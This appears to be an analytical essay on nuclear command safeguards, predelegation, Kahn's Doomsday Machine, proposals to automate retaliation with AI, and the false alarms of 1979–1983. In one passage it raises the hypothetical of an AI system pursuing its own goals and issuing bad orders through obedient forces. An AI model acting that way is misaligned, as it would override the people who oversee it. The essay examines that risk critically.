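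|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Two | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,200 |
| All five | 1 in a million billion | 41 in 100 |

These probabilities are invented, but the group of five is realistic. When Bruce Blair was a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, he was responsible for ten missiles and served as a backup for 40 more, according to the National Park Service. Requiring two crews makes an unauthorized launch far less likely without making retaliation much less certain. But the calculation only works if the crews act independently. If something could mislead all five at once, the second vote would give little protection.

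The Air Force can also launch the missiles without the underground crews. Wiese reports that an aircraft could launch them by radio if every crew in the missile field had been compromised. This makes it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation and for the crews to prevent a launch by refusing.

### The argument over eight zeros

A coded lock stops two officers from agreeing to launch without an order, because the missiles need a secret code that only higher command can send. Blair and the Air Force have long disputed whether Minuteman had this protection in its early years.

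In 2004, Blair asked Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, what he had believed in the 1960s about the locks on Minuteman missiles. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) called this the case of the missing "permissive action links," the technical name for coded locks on nuclear weapons. According to Blair, the unlock code was 00000000 throughout the height of the Cold War, and the crews knew it. He explained that Strategic Air Command worried less about an unauthorized launch than about a delay in carrying out a real order, according to IFLScience's *Your password may be stronger than US nuclear codes*.

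The Air Force told Congress that crews had never used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair (2015) disputed this, citing the Air Force's own manuals. A 1973 manual listed all zeros as the normal setting, and the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. The first checklist to mention an unlock code dates from 1978. Blair said he and thousands of other former crew members could confirm that the setting stayed at zeros during the launch procedure.

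Strategic Air Command's history for 1977 is even better evidence that the launch centers had held the enabling code. Blair quotes a passage from it about a program that required the command to remove the code from the centers that year to prevent unauthorized launches. From then on, crews would receive the code only as part of a launch order.

Blair and the Air Force may partly disagree about what counts as a code. If the zeros were only the panel's resting position, and crews never had to enter anything, the Air Force could deny that eight zeros were ever a launch code. That would not help its case much, because a lock that opens at its resting position doesn't keep anyone out. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin objected in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004) that Blair had confused permissive action links with other "use control systems." This distinction matters for the history of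 the technology, but it doesn't rebut the claim that crews could launch without a secret supplied from outside. Blair's evidence for that claim is much stronger than the Air Force's evidence against it.

The 1977 change came about because Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by using fewer crews. The remaining officers would be on duty more often, so the command decided to let one sleep while the other kept watch. Blair says that officers had already been doing this for years in violation of the two-person rule. The real codes were there to make up for the weaker human safeguard. The machine made it safer to rely less on people, but it only withheld a code and couldn't launch anything by itself.

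### Permission in advance

Locks and codes don't help if the president dies before giving an order. From the 1950s on, American presidents dealt with that danger through predelegation, which meant authorizing some military commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons.

In late 1956, President Dwight Eisenhower gave air-defense forces advance permission to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). He approved broader guidelines in May 1957 and, in late 1959, instructions for the commanders responsible for Europe, the Atlantic and the strategic bomber and missile force.

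On paper, the conditions were strict. The Joint Chiefs' instructions to the head of Strategic Air Command, in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, applied when a nuclear attack on the United States had "in fact occurred" and nobody could reach the Joint Chiefs. Commanders first had to confirm the attack by procedures the president had approved. Their authority lasted only until they could contact the president or a successor.

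Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, describes Eisenhower tightening the drafts so that nobody would assume the authority to use nuclear weapons "through accident or misinformation." He thought giving it to a local commander would be "getting pretty far out," and wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions. He also asked the deputy secretary of defense to meet them to make sure they agreed on the letter and spirit of the text.

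Even so, the text left a lot to judgment. Outside the United States, a commander could respond to a "major assault" on "major U.S. forces," and the instructions mostly didn't specify whether the attack had to be nuclear. Burr points out that if Soviet-led forces had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany with non-nuclear weapons, the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first. Eisenhower could leave "major" vague because he trusted the commanders to understand what he meant, but anyone programming a computer to follow these instructions would have had to define the word in advance.

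Predelegation gave commanders the most freedom where the risk of starting a wider war seemed lowest. The National Security Archive describes presidents as willing to authorize "almost automatic" nuclear use against incoming bombers. In a 1964 summary for President Johnson, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote that senior commanders could attack threatening targets in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas without consulting the president. In other cases, they had to make every effort to reach him first. If Soviet forces attacked American troops abroad but not the United States, commanders could strike the attackers but could not automatically strike Soviet territory.

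This helps explain why the Air Force could accept so much automation in BOMARC. A mistaken launch might have killed the passengers of an airliner and spread fallout over Canada, but it wouldn't have destroyed Moscow. Attacking bombers would also have been approaching quickly, and waiting for the president might have made it too late to stop them. Commanders gave both machines and subordinates more freedom when the weapon was for defense and time was short.

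Kennedy kept Eisenhower's instructions, although Bundy had warned him in January 1961 that a subordinate who couldn't reach him might start a nuclear war. In January 1963, McNamara told colleagues that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and concluded that only the president should decide how to respond. But in 1964 he recommended updated instructions that were basically the same, and Johnson approved them.

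During the 1964 election campaign, Johnson publicly denied that any such authority existed, and he didn't correct the record when Bundy advised him to make a statement. In the same period, according to the National Security Archive, the Air Force made a film arguing that an unauthorized launch could not start a nuclear war, but never used it publicly. Under predelegation, however, a general could have started a nuclear war with full authorization, without hearing from the president.

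It isn't clear whether or when predelegation ended. Blair's research indicates that it lasted at least until the late 1980s. When the first documents came out in 1998, the White House declined to comment, and unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times that some elements of it still existed.

The secrecy also limited predelegation's deterrent effect. Predelegation could make retaliation more likely after an attack on Washington, but it could deter a Soviet leader only if he suspected that it existed.

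### Are the crews themselves a safeguard?

In *Single points of failure in military AI command* (October 2026), the researcher Stefan Torges argues that people's ability to refuse orders gives militaries a protection they rarely think about. Torges calls this independence a "safety valve." Soldiers mostly obey, but they can question an order that doesn't fit what they see, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is plainly illegal. If perfectly obedient machines replace them, a single bad order at the top could spread through the whole force. The order might come from a hacker, a leader staging a coup, or an AI system pursuing its own goals.

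Torges uses nuclear command as a model for solving this problem, because nuclear states have always had to control overwhelming force through a few people. He divides these states' protections into integrity of command, containment and soundness of command. Minuteman has all three, but to very different degrees.

Integrity of command means the force acts only on genuine orders. This is Minuteman's strongest protection, at least since 1977. The crews authenticate each order, the missiles need a code from higher command, and Wiese's interviewees say the missile complex normally has no connection to outside computer systems. A machine could probably check codes as well as two officers can.

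Containment limits the damage if one part of the system fails or falls into the wrong hands. The National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile* describes 15 launch centers for 150 silos near one South Dakota base, or ten missiles per center. The second vote keeps any one center from launching even its own ten. But containment protects much less against a mistake higher up, because a genuine order to launch the whole force goes to every center, and every crew has the same instructions to obey it.

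Soundness of command is protection against a genuine order that is wrong. It might require a second person to approve the order, or allow subordinates to refuse it on narrow grounds such as illegality. Minuteman has little of this protection. The president can order a launch alone, and although four officers in two crews must act, they know very little about why the order came, and their job is to confirm who sent it, not whether it makes sense. Minuteman fits well with Torges's expectation that leaders will resist this kind of protection because it limits their own power, while integrity and containment help them keep control.

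The Air Force also tries to select crews who won't refuse a launch order. Its Personnel Reliability Program screens out people who might launch without orders, but Wiese writes that it also screens out those less likely to turn their keys when ordered. Other crews can outvote one that refuses, and a crew in an aircraft can launch the missiles in place of all of them. To stop an authorized launch, many people would have to refuse at about the same time. Torges's argument is therefore more convincing for an army, where a coup needs the cooperation of thousands of soldiers, than for a missile force designed to work despite a few refusals.

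Human judgment probably matters more at the earlier stage, when officers decide whether a warning is real. They can compare it with data from other sensors and with what they know about the political situation, as several did during the false alarms of 1979 to 1983. A launch crew has only a coded message and a few minutes. Still, some officers might hesitate if an order arrived unexpectedly in a calm period, and we have no reason to expect that a machine built only to check codes would do the same.

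Replacing the crews with AI could also weaken the protection of requiring two votes. In the example with five crews, the chance of an unauthorized launch was 1 in 100,000 because two crews had to go wrong separately. If the same software ran all five centers, a fault that made one of them vote to launch would probably make the others do so too. The chance could then be as high as 1 in 1,000, a hundred times greater.

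## The Doomsday Machine and the case for automatic retaliation

In 1960 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, described an imaginary machine that would respond to a nuclear attack by destroying all human life. Many people then expected any nuclear war to be total and automatic, and Kahn wanted to show the consequences of that view. He opposed building the machine, and his objections also apply to milder schemes, including one that two American deterrence specialists proposed in 2019.

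### Kahn's device

Kahn presented the Doomsday Machine in *On Thermonuclear War*, which Air Force Magazine later excerpted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). He supposed that the United States could build a device whose only function was to kill everyone. It would cost about $10 billion and be buried thousands of feet underground. A computer connected to hundreds of sensors around the country would set off the device if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States.

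According to *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, non-accident-prone and controllable. The Doomsday Machine does very well on the first four. It threatens the worst possible punishment, the enemy can't stop it, anyone can understand it, and it costs little compared with fleets of bombers and missiles. Kahn thought it would also keep accidents to a minimum, provided the programmers made no coding errors. That is a lot to assume, because nobody can test the machine by letting it run. Still, the device waits for bombs to explode, so a false reading from a warning radar couldn't set it off.

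The Doomsday Machine fails completely on control. If deterrence breaks down for any reason, Kahn wrote, the machine "kills too many people and kills them too automatically." Giving leaders control of the trigger didn't satisfy him either, because he doubted any government would spend billions to give a few people that power over the world. He expected most leaders to prefer a large risk of surprise attack, or even something close to surrender.

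Kahn also imagined a version that would enforce obedience, which he called the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine. The United States would write a criminal code detailing every act forbidden to the Soviet Union, supply the computer with information about world affairs, and announce that any violation would end the world. Kahn expected the Soviets to rush to build their own machine and publish their own code. The two codes would almost certainly conflict, since the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side from building a Doomsday Machine.

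To enforce a criminal code, the computer would have to tell obedience from disobedience, which is much harder. Unlike Colossus, the machine has only one punishment, so it can't give a small penalty for a small offense.

With a third device, the Homicide Pact Machine, an attack would automatically lead the two countries to destroy each other. Kahn thought it had many of the same faults, though less extreme. He worried about it more because people no longer found the idea bizarre.

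Daniel Ellsberg, who worked with Kahn at RAND, argues that the superpowers ended up with doomsday machines anyway. In *Omnicide*, he writes that the American and Russian arsenals, with their crews, computers and war plans, could, if used, put enough smoke into the stratosphere to ruin harvests worldwide and starve nearly everyone. But these arsenals lack the feature that troubled Kahn most, because people can still decide not to launch.

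### Giving up the choice

The best argument for automatic retaliation is that a president might decide not to retaliate after an attack. Retaliation can't bring back the dead, and firing at the enemy's cities may only invite more attacks. In a passage Wohlstetter quotes, Kahn wrote that a president whose anger had cooled might see less sense in revenge than in "trying to make the best of a bad situation." An attacker who expects the president to reason this way has less to fear.

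Thomas Schelling argued that a state can gain by losing the ability to reconsider, like the driver in the game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2005* (2005) credits him with showing that a party can strengthen its position by openly worsening its own options. The Belfer Center's *Schelling helped stop cold war turning very hot* gives the example of a general who burns the bridges behind his own army. His soldiers fight harder because they can't retreat, and the enemy may hesitate to attack them.

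A machine programmed to retaliate would make a nuclear threat more credible. An article in War on the Rocks, an online national security magazine, quotes the economist Thomas Schelling on a "little black box" that launches automatically. The more automatic it is, he wrote, "the less incentive the enemy has to test my intentions."

The academy also credits Schelling with showing that uncertain retaliation is more credible and more efficient than certain retaliation. This is compatible with the argument for the black box because the two ideas deal with different problems. The box helps a state whose enemy thinks it will back down, while uncertainty helps a state that doesn't need to promise certain destruction because a moderate risk is frightening enough. Which idea applies depends on how likely the enemy already thinks retaliation is.

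### Dr. Strangelove's objection

Stanley Kubrick took the idea of the Doomsday Machine from Kahn, with whom he had discussed it, for his 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has one. An American commander sends bombers to attack the country without the president's permission. The Soviet leader has already switched on the machine but hasn't told the world, and a single bomb from a B-52 sets it off.

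Dr. Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser, explains that the machine has to be automatic and impossible to stop, because that is what makes it terrifying. He also points out that keeping it secret defeats its purpose. A secret machine can still retaliate, but it can't deter an attacker who doesn't know it exists.

Announcing the machine might not have saved the world in the film. Schelling observed that a threat can't work on someone who can't hear it, can't understand it or can't control himself. An announcement would have let the Americans hear the threat. But the American president is already trying to stop the attack and can't call back the last bomber, so no threat against him could have prevented the explosion or the machine's retaliation against his country and everyone else.

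Even a state that wants to publicize its machine may struggle to prove that it exists. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, point out that no government is likely to show an enemy the source code, since the enemy might find a weakness in it. Leaders also dislike giving up personal control, which makes a claim that they have done so harder to believe. And if such a claim brings an advantage, a state could lie about having automated its weapons to avoid the risk of actually doing so.

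### How much retaliation is enough?

A simple example shows what automation adds. Suppose an attacker gains 10 if nobody retaliates and loses 100 if somebody does. If *q* is the chance of retaliation, the attacker can expect on average

10 × (1 − *q*) − 100 × *q* = 10 − 110*q*.

Attacking is worse than doing nothing once *q* exceeds 10/110, or about 9 percent. With a 50 percent chance of retaliation, the attacker can expect to lose 45. A machine that raised the chance to 95 percent would increase the expected loss to 94.5, but it would not add any deterrence, because a sensible attacker would already have decided not to attack at 50 percent.

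However, the machine adds a new risk, which is that it could launch by mistake. If, for illustration, the chance of a mistaken launch were 1 percent each year, the chance of at least one in 30 years would be 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, it would be about 3 percent, which is still a lot of risk to accept for no extra deterrence.

Kahn asked people a similar question: would they choose a force that no attack could destroy but that had a 1 percent risk of starting an accidental war, or a force that was safe from accidents but vulnerable to a clever attack? According to Wohlstetter, most people chose the second. Kahn also thought that a small risk of utter destruction might deter a nation better than the certainty of less damage, which fits a threshold as low as 9 percent.

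The result changes if the attacker has reason to expect little retaliation, has more to gain, or is afraid to wait.

| Case | Chance of retaliation needed to deter | Chance without the machine | Does the machine, at 95%, make the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker gains 10 or loses 100 | 9% | 50% | No |
| The same, but people would probably not retaliate | 9% | 5% | Yes |
| The attacker gains 150 or loses 100 | 60% | 50% | Yes |
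| The attacker gains 10 or loses 100, but expects to lose 60 by waiting | 64% | 50% | Yes |

The second case matters most for automation. With only a 5 percent chance of retaliation, the attacker can expect to gain 4.5 by attacking, and a machine could turn that gain into a large expected loss.

The machine might deter even an attacker who doubted that it existed. Suppose the attacker expects a 95 percent chance of retaliation if the machine is real and a 5 percent chance if it isn't. The overall chance of retaliation passes 9 percent once the attacker is about 5 percent sure that the machine is real. Schwartz and Horowitz similarly conclude that a claim of automation can deter attackers who don't fully believe it. This helps a state that wants to deter, but it also means that a plausible bluff could provide most of the benefit with none of the risk of a mistaken launch.

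In the last case, the attacker strikes because it fears being attacked first. A machine may increase that fear. Kahn warned that forces that look "trigger-happy" could push the Soviets into striking early, and he thought some people would find a Doomsday Machine more provoking than an attack. If the machine makes waiting seem more dangerous, it raises both the chance of retaliation and how high that chance must be to deter an attack.

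People are also least likely to carry out a nuclear threat when the offense is small. Few would expect a president to start a nuclear war over a border incident, so automating the threat could make it much more credible. But small offenses would be the hardest for a computer to identify, and a mistaken nuclear strike over one would be the hardest to justify. Automation therefore has the strongest theoretical case in the situations that Kahn's criminal code was meant to cover, and would also be most dangerous there.

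### An American "dead hand"

"Dead Hand" is a nickname for Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the country's leaders had died. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, suggested that the United States might need an automated system too. They were mainly concerned that new weapons were leaving the president too little time to respond.

Lowther and McGiffin started from the idea that deterrence depends on an enemy believing that the United States can detect an attack, decide how to respond and direct its forces. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive, but missiles had already cut the warning time to half an hour or less. Lowther and McGiffin quoted a RAND engineer who said a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch. They also worried about stealthy cruise missiles that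 fly low along indirect routes and could destroy parts of the command system before anyone detected the missiles.

Under their proposal, the president would approve responses to different kinds of attack in advance. An AI system would detect an attack, choose the response that fit it and order the launch. They said this would go well beyond a dead man's switch, because the system would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat.

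They were less certain than their title suggests. They preferred a narrow system to one that learned for itself, because a computer can't practice on real nuclear wars the way it can learn the board game Go by playing it repeatedly. They warned that AI was "no panacea" and wrote that whether the United States built such a system was "not our primary concern." They mostly wanted readers to accept that time was running short.

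The argument has a gap where it deals with stealthy missiles, because an AI can't detect a missile that American sensors miss. Automation can save the minutes that people spend assessing a warning and choosing a response, but those minutes matter only if the United States must launch before the missiles land.

The proposal drew attention quickly. In *Strangelove redux*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Field (2019) summed it up as giving AI control over the launch button. That accurately describes the moment of launch but omits the president's earlier role in choosing the responses.

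### The threat and the data

Within a month, Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, published a reply, *Whither Skynet?* (2019), which argued that the new Russian weapons had not changed the strategic balance much. Russia's Avangard, which glides toward its target after a rocket launch, is hard to track. But over a long flight it is slower than an ordinary long-range missile, so it gives the president more time. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can attack coastal cities, but it can't get near the headquarters of Strategic Command in Nebraska. O'Brien thought Russia had designed such weapons mainly to get past American missile defenses.

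His argument was weaker on cruise missiles launched from submarines. He accepted that they could threaten Washington and were difficult to detect, but replied that this had been true for decades. Such missiles could still kill a president, but their long history does show that the United States had already found ways to manage the threat, such as spreading its leaders among several fixed and mobile sites.

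O'Brien's objection about data is harder to answer. Before a war, an enemy has a strong incentive to feed false information to American sensors. Once fighting starts, it may destroy the sensors and communication lines that an automated system relies on. A computer playing Go always has complete data on the board, but one running a nuclear war might be unable to determine whether a silent radar had failed, lost its connection or been bombed. If engineers made the system ignore such losses, it might also ignore the first signs of a real attack.

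He did want to use AI to sort intelligence. In 1962, American photographs showed the Soviet cargo ship Aleksandrovsk loading at a known nuclear warhead storage site and later unloading in Cuba. CIA analysts didn't connect the photographs until January 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had ended. With software that connected them sooner, the president could have learned that warheads were probably already in Cuba while military leaders were planning to bomb and invade the island. This use of AI would have given people better information while leaving the decisions to them.

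Hacking is another danger. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games in which Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer gave some players a way to attack the computers in an opponent's nuclear command system, and many used it. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with this advantage launched a nuclear attack. An automated system meant to deter an attack might therefore tempt an enemy to strike first if the enemy believed it could disable the system.

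### Manual and automatic

Under the more detailed proposal in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024), a new president would meet with advisers soon after the election, study a wide range of possible attacks and choose a response to each. Staff would enter these choices into the system, which could then run in either of two modes.

In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and show the president the response, chosen in advance, that best matched the attack. The president would still decide. In automatic mode, the system would match the attack to a stored response and authorize the launch on its own. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary, hoping to make it back down.

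Manual mode addresses a real weakness. Lowther and McGiffin point out that presidents don't take part in nuclear exercises, so a president would face the most important decision of the job without having practiced it. Thinking through the options in peacetime would help, and it doesn't require automated launch.

Unlike Kahn's machine, automatic mode doesn't have to run all the time, which is an important advantage. If the risk of a mistaken launch were a constant 1 percent a year, two weeks of operation would carry a risk of only about 0.04 percent. The real risk during those two weeks could be much higher, since forces would be moving and sensors might be under attack. The switch also weakens the commitment, because a president who can turn the system on can probably turn it off again, so an adversary could go on testing the president's nerve.

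To prevent errors, several algorithms of different designs would have to agree on an assessment before the system passed it on. If they disagreed, a person would have to step in. Lowther and McGiffin compare this to stacking slices of Swiss cheese so that the holes don't line up.

As with the votes of the Minuteman crews, this works well only if the errors are independent, and one faulty sensor could mislead every algorithm. Requiring agreement also means that the system misses more real attacks. If each of three algorithms recognizes 95 percent of real attacks and their errors are independent, all three will recognize only about 86 percent. In the other 14 percent, the system would leave the decision to a person, but it is meant for situations in which there may be no time for a person to decide, or nobody left alive to do it.

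Lowther and McGiffin say their design avoids giving AI decision-making authority, since the president has already chosen each response. But in automatic mode the computer still decides whether an attack is happening and which scenario it resembles. A president may have planned for a massive Russian attack and for a single North Korean missile, and then face three missiles of uncertain origin, for which even the closest stored response could be terrible.

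### Retaliating without a machine

In 2019, Lowther and McGiffin also offered three alternatives to an AI system. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, for example by putting missiles on roads and railways. It could plan to strike first if intelligence showed an attack was imminent. Or it could place missiles close to its adversaries, so that they too had little warning and might agree to arms control. Under the first option, many Americans, possibly including the president, would die before any response. The second and third would make everyone more nervous.

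That drawback is a weaker argument for automation than it seems, because a machine that retaliates after an attack doesn't save those people either. One that launches on warning might destroy some enemy missiles still on the ground, but it can't stop the ones already in flight.

O'Brien preferred to make it harder for an enemy to cut off the president or destroy the whole force. The United States already keeps ballistic missile submarines at sea, and he suggested adding mobile command posts and backup communications. The next presidential aircraft could refuel in midair, which would give the president extra hours in a relatively safe place. Submarines could also carry "letters of last resort," as British submarines do. These contain a leader's sealed instructions, which the commander opens if the government at home has been destroyed. Like Lowther and McGiffin's stored responses, the letters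 let a leader choose in advance, but a human crew has to establish what has happened, which can take days.

Ellsberg would go further and dismantle the Minuteman missiles. He argues that the danger of a false alarm leading to a nuclear attack comes almost entirely from vulnerable land-based missiles, which both countries keep ready to launch within minutes. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend strengthening second-strike forces because a state that is sure it can retaliate has less need to automate its defenses.

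These measures address only part of the problem. For people to retaliate, someone with authority must survive, the order must reach the weapons, and the survivors must be willing to give it. Suppose an attacker estimates the first two chances at 50 percent each and the third at 30 percent. The chance of retaliation is then 7.5 percent, just too low to deter in the earlier example. If better command posts and communications raised the first two chances to 90 percent each, the chance of retaliation would rise to about 24 percent, which is more than enough to deter.

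No submarine or aircraft can make the survivors more willing to retaliate. If the attacker thought there was only a 10 percent chance that they would choose to, the same improvements would bring the overall chance of retaliation to about 8 percent, and a machine could still deter an attacker when those improvements would not. But the attacker would have to be almost 90 percent sure that the leaders of a country it had just devastated would choose not to use the submarines they still had at sea.

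## The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

An automated launch system would act on whatever its warning computers reported. In November 1979, June 1980 and September 1983, American or Soviet computers reported nuclear attacks that were not happening. Declassified records describe in some detail what the officers on duty saw and did, so we can work out what a machine would have done with the same data.

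Two of the alarms began at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint command of the United States and Canada that operated from inside a mountain in Colorado. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes how its warnings traveled. NORAD analyzed data from every satellite and radar and sent the results to Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the Pentagon's command center and a backup center in Maryland. Those three posts also received some data directly from the satellites and from the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles, so their officers could compare NORAD's analysis with that data.

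If something looked wrong, the four posts held a conference call. Duty officers handled the lowest level, a Missile Display Conference. A Threat Assessment Conference brought in senior commanders and set off precautions such as preparing command aircraft for takeoff. The highest level, a Missile Attack Conference, would have included the president, but nobody had ever convened one.

### November 1979: a test on the live display

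On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens displayed a simulated attack written to test the warning system. They showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, says the pattern looked like an all-out attack on command centers, bombers and land-based missiles.

Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) includes the explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown gave President Carter. NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was false, so they began the alert procedures. A senior officer at the Pentagon's center convened a Threat Assessment Conference. Within a minute, officers there and at Strategic Air Command noticed that NORAD's display didn't match the data directly from the sensors. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The display showed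 more than 200 submarine missiles in flight, but the radars had found none.

Brown wrote that the conference judged the attack false in less than six minutes. An Air Force history note, *November 9, 1979*, says the test data flowed for three minutes and that NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that no attack was under way. By then ten fighters had taken off. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war had also taken off, without him aboard.

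Accounts disagree about whether the nuclear forces went on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) says that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. He had reason to reassure the president, but he was writing within two weeks of the event and admitted that the other aircraft had taken off by mistake, so his account is probably more reliable.

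Smith, in *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, says the testers meant to use an offline backup but ran the simulation on the live system. NORAD spent months trying to reproduce the failure and couldn't. In a letter held by the National Security Archive, its commander concluded that the cause was human error, computer error or both. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but was refused for lack of money. After the alarm, it got a separate test center for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors.

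Brown assured Carter that a new rule, which required testers to warn everyone in advance, had made a repeat impossible. But test data entered the live system as real on March 5 and March 6, 1980, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On the first day a radar's computer treated a simulated target as real, and on the second an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. People were watching both tests and recognized the errors at once.

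### June 1980: a failed chip

A 46-cent computer chip caused the next false alarm. On May 28, 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the one in Maryland briefly showed 9,000, too briefly for anyone to respond. Six days later, on June 3, false numbers appeared again and remained for longer. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs that day's events from official accounts, which differ on some details.

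| Time (Eastern) | What the displays showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | Strategic Air Command: 2 submarine missiles, then 200 | Its officers called NORAD, which had detected none |
| 2:27 | | Strategic Air Command ordered bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 2:28–2:29 | Strategic Air Command: display cleared | NORAD gave the all-clear, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed aboard |
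| 2:31 | Strategic Air Command: 2,020 land-based missiles | |
| 2:37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine missiles | |
| 2:39–2:40 | Pentagon, soon afterward: 220 land-based missiles that had already landed | The duty officer convened a Missile Display Conference, and NORAD judged the data false |
| 2:49 | | The duty officer raised it to a Threat Assessment Conference |
| 2:51 | | The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
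| 2:54 | | NORAD formally reported that there was no attack |
| 2:57–2:58 | | The conference ended, and then Strategic Air Command's alert |

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, explains the changing numbers. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A small computer that prepared the messages began replacing some zeros with twos at random. NORAD's own screen got its data by another route, so it never showed the false missiles. NORAD also had no display of what it was sending to the other posts.

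Hart and Goldwater report that officers at every post decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't fit any pattern a real attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different attacks. But the response continued to escalate. The command plane took off 11 minutes after NORAD called the data false and stayed in the air for several hours.

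The senators accepted the explanation that the duty officer had called the higher conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* argues that this is far too generous, because officers who were sure the data were false could have ended the incident much earlier. It suggests that they were following checklists that didn't cover what to do when nobody trusted the display. That seems the better explanation, especially given what happened next.

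On June 6, NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault, and the false missiles reappeared. A program installed to catch the error missed it. Although the system was by then known to produce false warnings, Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to start their engines. The command had told its duty officers to alert the crews after any sign of an attack. It later told them that, under most conditions, they should first compare NORAD's data with the direct data.

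One of these alarms probably reached Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at home. According to a memoir by Robert Gates, quoted by the National Security Archive, Brzezinski's military assistant, Odom, woke him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski let his wife sleep, thinking that everyone would soon be dead. He was a minute from phoning the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates dates the calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to June 3, 1980. The June date fits better, since that alarm came in the middle of the night and produced similar numbers.

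Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war, while GAO (1985) told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions." Both descriptions can be right. The crews had no order to attack, and many more steps remained between starting an engine and dropping a bomb. But according to the National Security Archive's summary of political scientist Scott Sagan's argument, commanders might have launched the bombers if the alarm had come during a crisis or a Soviet missile test.

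### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow that checked warnings from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The alarm sounded for one American missile, then another, until the computer had reported five.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstruct the probable cause of the 1983 alarm. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was nearly 32,000 kilometers up and viewed the American missile fields from a low angle, which its designers had chosen so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. But around the equinox, the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana could line up so that high clouds reflected sunlight toward the satellite, brightly enough to look like the hot exhaust of a rocket.

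Petrov had to judge the satellite report before radar could check it, because Soviet radars could detect warheads only after the warheads rose above the horizon, perhaps 15 minutes before impact. He believed that the United States would start a war with a massive attack, and the satellites had reported just five missiles, so he treated the alarm as false.

Petrov also knew the equipment better than most duty officers would have. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time improving the system's algorithms, and says the system went into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. He thought the investigators who questioned him afterward wanted to blame a person for faults in the hardware. The next year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the missile fields from a very different angle, so that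 sunlight couldn't blind both satellites at once.

### What an automated system would have done

Whether an automated system would have started a war in these cases depends on its launch rule and on where it got its data. The table applies four possible rules to the three alarms.

| Launch rule | November 1979 | June 1980 | September 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch if the warning computer reports any attack | Launch | Launch | Launch |
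| Launch if it reports at least 100 missiles | Launch | Launch | Don't launch |
| Launch if satellites and radars, read directly, both detect an attack | Don't launch | Don't launch | Don't launch |
| Launch only after nuclear explosions | Don't launch | Don't launch | Don't launch |

The June result holds only if the machine was at Strategic Air Command or the Pentagon, because at NORAD it would have received no false warning. A very fast machine at Strategic Air Command might also have launched on May 28, when the display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, too briefly for people to react.

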